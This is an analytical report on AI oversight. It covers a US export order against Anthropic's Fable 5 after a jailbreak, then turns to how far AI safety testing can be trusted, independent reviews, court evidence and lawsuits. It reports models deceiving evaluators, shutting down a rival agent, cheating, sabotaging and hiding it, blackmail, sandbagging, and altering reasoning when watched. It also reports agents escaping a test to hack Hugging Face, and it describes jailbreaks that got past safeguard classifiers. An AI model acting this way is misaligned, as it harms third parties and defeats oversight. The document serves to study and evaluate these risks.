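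The government's side comes mostly from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks also said Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials felt Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security problem. No one disputed that the findings proved someone had bypassed a safeguard, but how much the bypass would help an attacker was a separate question.

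Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude, accusing it of a "lack of seriousness" and recalling the dispute over the telecoms company. How a developer responds to a reported flaw is fair evidence of its competence, but a few hours of argument by phone is not much to judge by, especially when the developer has no written account of what it should fix. One source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) suggested that the answer might be an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but no company could know when it had met that standard.

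The government ran its own tests, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, but published no results. By Anthropic's summary, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI had asked for further fixes. Safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing, but such a gap would be a better reason to repair Fable than to withdraw it.

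### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a system adds to what attackers could already do without it. Suppose attackers would do $10 billion of damage in a year with the tools they already have, and $10.1 billion if they could also use a jailbroken Fable 5. The marginal risk of Fable 5 is then $0.1 billion. An authority that counted the full $10.1 billion against it would be including $10 billion of damage that would happen anyway.

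To try to measure this difference, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. It found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. For the particular results Amazon obtained, the marginal risk was therefore close to zero.

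Kimi is the most important comparison because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so restricting American companies would not take the capability away from attackers. If GPT-5.5 were the only other model that could match Fable's results, the government could restrict both and make the capability harder to get.

The comparison is seriously limited, however, because Anthropic tested the other models on flaws that Fable had found during the jailbreak, not on the hardest flaws Fable could find. Models that all find easy flaws may still differ greatly in ability. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. The government could reasonably worry that a bypass with harmless results would soon lead to a more dangerous one.

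An administration official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. The security experts disagreed, calling models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, even a complete jailbreak of Fable would have added less danger than officials feared.

The marginal risk from the jailbreak is therefore q × M, where q is the chance that attackers could extend the technique to Fable's full abilities and M is the extra harm they would then do. Anthropic's comparison shows that the technique had added almost nothing so far, which is only indirect evidence about q.

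Anthropic's account of its safeguards bears on q more directly. Fable uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. It says Amazon's technique got past the blocks on requests in this margin but did not give access to the dangerous abilities. Officials could have checked this by trying the technique on plainly harmful tasks. If they did, they have not published the results.

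The simple cost rule gives the government some support. With the earlier figures of $50 billion for the harm and $1 billion for a suspension, suspending the model is justified once q exceeds about 2%. But this suspension was probably expensive. It affected a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. It also deprived defenders of a tool for repairing software, so its cost includes the attacks they would have prevented. If the total cost was $5 billion, the threshold rises to about 9%. A pause of two or three days would cost much less than one lasting "until further notice", as Lutnick's did, so the same evidence could justify a short pause but not an open-ended one.

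After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and
- how easily other people could find it.

The scale's first criterion is marginal risk. The companies it would apply to are writing the scale, so a regulator should be careful about adopting it whole. It also rates a known jailbreak but gives little information about the one that might follow. Still, scoring each criterion would require an official to make specific claims that a developer could answer.

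### Why "any jailbreak" is too broad a standard

Anthropic warned that restricting a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts agree with the premise. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks, and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

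If every model has a jailbreak, finding one does not help to identify the dangerous developers. In the earlier example, 1% of the 10,000 operators were dangerous, and so were 8% of those flagged by a test with some errors. If a test flags all 10,000, only 1% of those flagged are dangerous. Officials would then have grounds to restrict any developer and would have to choose among them on some other basis.

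That is especially worrying here because the government was already in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation. The administration said the two matters were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating his earlier decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

According to press accounts, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They settled for a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Neither Anthropic nor the government claimed that the classifier made Fable impossible to jailbreak.

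In practice, the government seems to have restricted a model because it combined exceptional capability with a known bypass that the developer had not yet fixed. That is a much better test than "any jailbreak", because few models would meet the capability requirement. But officials explained that requirement only to reporters, after the order, and didn't say how to measure it. OpenAI or Google could not have used it to predict whether their next model would be restricted.

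### The export rule in the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs the Entity List, can send to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern exports to specific customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and nobody had used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

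Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation does not set a minimum probability. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for finding that risk. Those reports don't explain why a lawyer in Canada needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

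The second ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section, what evidentiary threshold he had applied, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

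A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users never receive its code or its weights, the numbers learned in training. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology wasn't transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

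Commerce has two possible answers. First, access may transfer some of the technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of another model's replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because the regulations exclude the compiled form of a program from the deemed-export rule even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Second, Rozenshtein suggests treating a dangerous answer as controlled technology if someone needs it to build a cyberattack tool. That argument covers only the dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, including their help with essays and spreadsheets.

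Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems closer to right as applied to ordinary users. The government's case is strongest for the model weights, which Anthropic never gave to customers, and weakest for remote access, which is mostly what the order stopped.

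### Limits on judicial review

Like Entity List decisions, "is informed" letters are exempt from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

This makes it hard for Anthropic to use its best argument, which is about marginal risk, in court. Anthropic could argue that remote access is not an export, or that the First Amendment protects a model's output. It would struggle to get a ruling that the jailbreak was trivial, or that Commerce had ignored Kimi and GPT-5.5. Marginal risk would therefore have little effect on whether a court upheld the order, even though it was central to whether the order made sense.

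Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Anthropic's Fable 5 and sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed the urgent need for an injunction.

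Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. That was probably sensible, because its preliminary injunction against the Pentagon had come 17 days after it sued, and the whole export order lasted 18. Disobeying the order while waiting for a ruling would have risked criminal penalties. The licence requirement also put the burden on Anthropic to prove to several agencies that its models were safe enough to return.

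### The review process under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a standing process. It works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold.
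2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners that will get early access.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days for the government's access, according to another law firm's summary on Mondaq. Trump expressly ruled out using the section to create a mandatory licence, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Just Security notes that he could not have imposed a permit scheme without some authority from Congress.

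The label "covered frontier model" describes a model's capability, not its developer's care or the strength of its safeguards, so it is a reason to examine a model but not by itself a reason to block one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes a government benchmark of this kind as the foundation that any workable mandatory system would need. This is a fair point in the order's favour, because officials who can measure capability themselves do not have to rely on a rival's phone call.

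The process is probably not voluntary in practice. A developer may legally refuse to take part, but it now knows that Commerce can shut down a model within hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress usually disagrees with the foundation, but its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

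### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's experience supports them. At officials' request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The limits lasted about two weeks.

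Nobody announced a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and Commerce did not issue an order, so OpenAI faced a real restriction without an official finding it could contest. A court would find it hard to review a request that OpenAI had accepted, even if OpenAI did so mainly because of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick listed the trusted partners that could use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that about 100 organisations had access by August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out.

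Some selectivity about who can use a model with few safeguards is reasonable. The dispute over the telecoms company shows why a government might want a say, since it may know things about a customer's owners that Anthropic does not. But leaving an organisation off the list implies that it is less trustworthy than its competitors, and without published criteria the organisation cannot tell whether the problem is its ownership, security, size or politics. Officials could publish the criteria and still keep intelligence about particular applicants secret.

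### Secrecy and the unpublished framework

There are good reasons to keep part of the process classified. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become a poor measure of the models' abilities. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which weaknesses American agencies know about. Details of a working jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it.

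These reasons justify hiding the test questions from the public, but not withholding the case against a model from the company that built it, which already knows far more about the model than the government does. They also do not require a secret threshold. De Mooy, writing in *Tech Policy Press*, points out that the government has long published export limits on encryption key lengths and computer performance while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Cyber capability is harder to reduce to one number, but officials could still describe the kinds of task that trigger a review.

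De Mooy also proposes that a model be cleared automatically when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. A developer would receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. Under such a deadline, an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. Her proposal partly addresses this risk by allowing a limited delay for more evidence.

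In *Lawfare*, Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards. He describes the order against Anthropic as a "standardless export letter" that relied on disputed technical facts and came amid personality conflicts. Days before the letter, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

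The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and decided to keep it secret. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments.

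## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and the limits of testing

Officials never published their tests of Fable 5, so outsiders had to judge the June order largely by Anthropic's account of its own model. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued more broadly that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims or behaving in ways that the developer did not intend. That argument did get an outside review in October, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR agreed that the risk was low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

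METR has no power to restrict anyone. But an agency or court deciding whether a developer is dangerous would probably have to rely on evidence like METR's review, which is an outside expert's opinion based mostly on the developer's own data.

### Anthropic's argument

The report covers models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which its staff used internally. Anthropic supported its conclusion with eight claims. The most important are that

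- the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing,
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm,
- severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely, and
- its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm that misalignment could cause.

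Anthropic gave four reasons for the third claim. It had not found such misalignment in earlier models, it had run experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour, it had looked at how it trained these models, and it had tested them. Anthropic judged hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one of these reasons, and "very unlikely" based on all four.

That step requires the four reasons to be fairly independent. If each check would miss a badly misaligned model half the time, and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. But a model that was good at hiding its aims might pass several checks because of that skill, and then all four could miss it close to 50% of the time.

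Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work. In one experiment, several copies of Claude competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

### What METR could see

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers therefore checked Anthropic's reasoning but could not check its data, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on interviews with Anthropic's staff as well as unredacted drafts.

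Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public sees only the reviews that a developer allows. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

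The terms have since improved. According to a report on a Japanese news site (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis.

### Why METR agreed

METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

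A weak model can be harmless whatever its aims are, so METR could accept the conclusion without accepting that the models were well aligned. But a conclusion that depends on the models being weak does not apply to stronger ones, so an authority could not use the October review as evidence that a model Anthropic trains in 2027 is safe.

The effect of the review would also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If an agency had to prove that Anthropic was dangerous, Anthropic could point out that an independent expert thought the risk was low. If Anthropic had to prove that its models were safe, as it would under a licensing system, the agency could quote "far from adequate" and refuse the licence.

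METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was a second review with a similar result. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially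 sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Both times, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. McCandlish gives plausible reasons for not publishing the full report, but they don't justify keeping it from a regulator that can protect trade secrets.

### Capability tests

METR's agreement depended on limited capabilities, so it matters how well anyone can measure them. METR often reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software.

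Success at a task proves that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have used poor instructions or tools, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than their predecessors on some biology tests. The models may be a little less capable in biology, but he worries that sandbagging may be part of the explanation.

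Tests also stop being useful once models pass nearly all of them. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this happened to Anthropic's tests of AI research ability before its February report, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The staff may well know more about a model than any benchmark can measure, but working for the company that makes it could bias their judgment.

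Someone also has to decide which test scores are alarming. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons in the August report. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), the weapons threshold had covered models that significantly help an attacker, and now covers only those that can replace scarce human experts. There may be good reasons for the change. But if a regulator ties a restriction to a developer's own threshold, the developer can avoid the restriction by raising the threshold.

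### Studies of how much a model helps novices

A high score on a biology exam doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Uplift studies test whether a model helps more directly, by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. The difference in how well the two groups do is an estimate of marginal risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models finished the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. On individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter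 or more than doubled it.

This trial found no significant uplift but did not rule out a doubling, so a developer and an agency could both cite it accurately while disagreeing about the risk. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date. This is hard to avoid because recruiting people and running laboratory work takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks.

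Developers don't always publish their own trials in enough detail to use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentions "concerning results in bio uplift trials" but gives no numbers. A court could hardly weigh that remark without knowing who took part, what they attempted and how the comparison group did.

### Attempts to defeat safeguards

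Red-teamers are testers who try to jailbreak a model. They can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but if they fail, they have proved only that people with their skills did not find one in the time they had.

Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes is therefore more informative. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. That is a large improvement, but a determined group could easily spend seven hours on a jailbreak.

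Safeguards don't always improve from one model to the next. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it had to adjust GPT-6.2's refusals after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Testers can also miss a weakness by sending only single requests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

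A high blocking rate can also sound safer than it is. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Real attempts resemble one another, which lowers the chance, and the developer may ban the account, but attackers also learn from their failures. A regulator should ask how many attempts someone can make before the developer notices.

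### Tests of how a model behaves

A capable model may still follow its instructions and respect limits. To find out, testers put models in situations where misbehaving would be useful and count how often they do it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which AI agents could cheat on a task:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
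| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison is fairer than if each developer had designed its own test. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is also very large. But the two Google models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the table, so a model's cheating rate doesn't describe its developer as a whole. An authority that wanted to restrict Google as a company would need other evidence, such as proof that its managers knew about the higher rate and sold the model for sensitive work anyway.

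Cheating on a test task is also very different from causing a catastrophe, and the rates depend on which scenarios the testers choose. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The researchers warned against ranking models on 20 runs each in scenarios they had picked to find failures. Twenty runs are enough to prove that a model will do something in at least one setting, but far too few to show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

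Test scores can also improve without a model becoming safer. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later Claude models never did, but Anthropic cautioned that they might have learned about the test beforehand.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose that testers run a model 300 times and it never fails. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

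(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures if people then used the model a million times. The real number may be zero, but the trials have not ruled out 10,000. The testers would need about three million failure-free trials to lower the upper bound to one failure in a million uses.

A developer therefore can't prove with a few hundred tests that its model almost never fails, and an agency can't use 300 clean trials to prove that the model is dangerous. When failures are rare but very harmful, testing alone often leaves the question open, and the party with the burden of proof then loses.

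The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real task in a thousand contains a conflict that makes the model fail, but no test contains such a conflict. A million uses would produce about 1,000 failures, even after three million trials without one.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its August report. In November OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This prediction is a guess, but it fits the trend.

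The earlier GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of runs on one of OpenAI's tests of computer use, compared with 18.8% for an older model. But in a separate test of whether it could evade oversight, it began to recognise that someone was watching and altered its written reasoning to suit the study, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The lower rate may be genuine, but a model that behaved well only under observation could produce the same number.

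Models that recognise tests can look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about what a test was for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and its experiments suggest that the explanation lies partly in what a model thinks the test is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models but were less reliable for estimating how often a model would fail.

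OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. When the task requires tools, another model simulates the tools' replies. A capable model may notice inconsistencies in those replies, and OpenAI expects to have to keep making the simulations more realistic.

### Incident records

Incidents in real use don't have this problem, because nobody designed them as tests. They can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes who failed to prevent it. OpenAI, for example, recorded an incident in which an agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages.

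In the best-documented cases, a test caused the incident. AISI switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, deliberately left the internet on, and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This is not an estimate of how often Fable 5, the public version, would do the same, because Fable 5 has the safeguards that AISI switched off.

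Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that thinks it is being tested may therefore behave worse than it would if it knew the consequences were real.

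Anthropic's search for these cases shows how incomplete a record can be. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found the fourth in a set the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. The larger search is much better evidence, although it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

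A monitoring failure can also keep incidents from being recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate Claude's answers, iXBT reports. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had disabled the filters and the logs that monitoring relied on. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as suspicious. People read 62 of those closely, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

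Anthropic would have had a clean record on these platforms for those eleven months because nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. An authority should give a developer credit for a clean record only if the developer can show that it would have noticed an incident.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and give as evidence that the model failed 50 hacking tasks. The argument would have to explain why those tasks are hard and varied enough to represent real attacks.

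Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. Lee and colleagues explain that they suit machines designed to a specification, with parts that behave predictably. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and those abilities can change when someone gives the model new tools. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

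Anthropic's August report works much like a safety case, and METR's review shows why this format is useful. METR could accept the claim about capabilities, doubt the claims about alignment and monitoring, and explain how this affected the conclusion. That would have been much harder if Anthropic had only announced that its models were safe.

But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers think of. Anthropic's February report did not consider the risk from the contractors' platforms, even though the platforms' filters were off when Anthropic published it. One of the eight claims in the August report is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and no test could prove that. A regulator could ask outsiders to propose dangers before the developer writes its case, so that the developer doesn't choose all the questions it has to answer.

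### Expert evidence in a US court

In a federal trial, an expert witness has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, has enough facts behind it, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that judges ask

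- whether anyone can test the method, and has,
- whether other experts have reviewed it,
- how often it gives wrong answers and what standards control its use, and
- whether experts in the field generally accept it.

Most AI tests would do reasonably well on the first question, since another team with the same model and settings can repeat them. The question about wrong answers is much harder. Gray Swan's 0.8% figure measures how often a model cheated. To measure how often the test misjudges models, researchers would have to know which models are really dangerous, and nobody has a reliable list.

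A judge would therefore probably let an expert testify that in 9 of 43 runs a model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, but might not let the expert conclude that the public version is likely to cause a catastrophe. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The U.S. Supreme Court let the trial judge exclude their opinions because a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. A developer could make the same objection to tests run with the safeguards off. The objection also applies to a developer's expert who infers from a few hundred artificial tasks that a model is safe for millions of users.

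These rules are looser where the most urgent decisions happen. Judges deciding on a preliminary injunction often consider evidence that they would exclude at trial, and they apply Rule 702 less strictly when there is no jury to mislead. Agencies mostly don't have to follow Rule 702. In *Biestek*, the Social Security case that defined substantial evidence, an expert testified about available jobs but refused to hand over her private survey data. The Supreme Court held that an agency could still rely on such testimony, depending on the circumstances. An agency might therefore be able to restrict a developer based on testimony from an evaluator whose data the developer had never seen, if the statute and due process allowed it.

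In an ordinary lawsuit, by contrast, an expert hired by one side must disclose the facts and data behind their opinion. METR's agreement to let Anthropic redact material would not normally stop a court from ordering that material disclosed, though the court could limit disclosure to the lawyers and their experts. Classified evidence is harder to challenge. For example, when courts review the government's designation of a foreign terrorist organisation, judges may read classified material that the organisation never sees. Congress could allow the same in cases involving AI developers, but METR's experience with Anthropic's reports suggests that much can depend on the withheld material.

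Under the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court, an opponent can usually use a developer's reports against it, but the developer can't as easily introduce them to prove that its models are safe. It would normally have to call witnesses whom the other side can question. This is fair because the developer chose what to put in the reports. According to iXBT, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the August report, and the review described it as mostly candid but criticized it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and accepted it as fair.

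The unequal treatment may also discourage candour, which a legislature could counter by requiring every developer to report the same things.

An opponent would still depend on the developer for most of the raw data. Anthropic used its own model to search the 133 million contractor conversations, and the finding of no clear misuse is based on that search. To test the finding, an opposing expert would need access to the transcripts and a different tool to search them.

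## The lawsuits against OpenAI and other developers

Incidents during testing are the main evidence in several lawsuits from 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this attack and others, and asked a San Francisco court to make the company change how it tests its models. On 12 November, a group of nonprofits had asked the same court to stop five companies from building any model more capable than their current best.

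No agency has made a finding in either case, so the court has nothing to defer to. The plaintiffs must prove both the facts and the danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests measured how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran them without the filters that keep its public models from carrying out such attacks, and relied on a closed research environment to contain the agents. According to California's complaint, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. They gained administrator access to several groups of its servers.

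OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents had reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but they did not try to alert any human.

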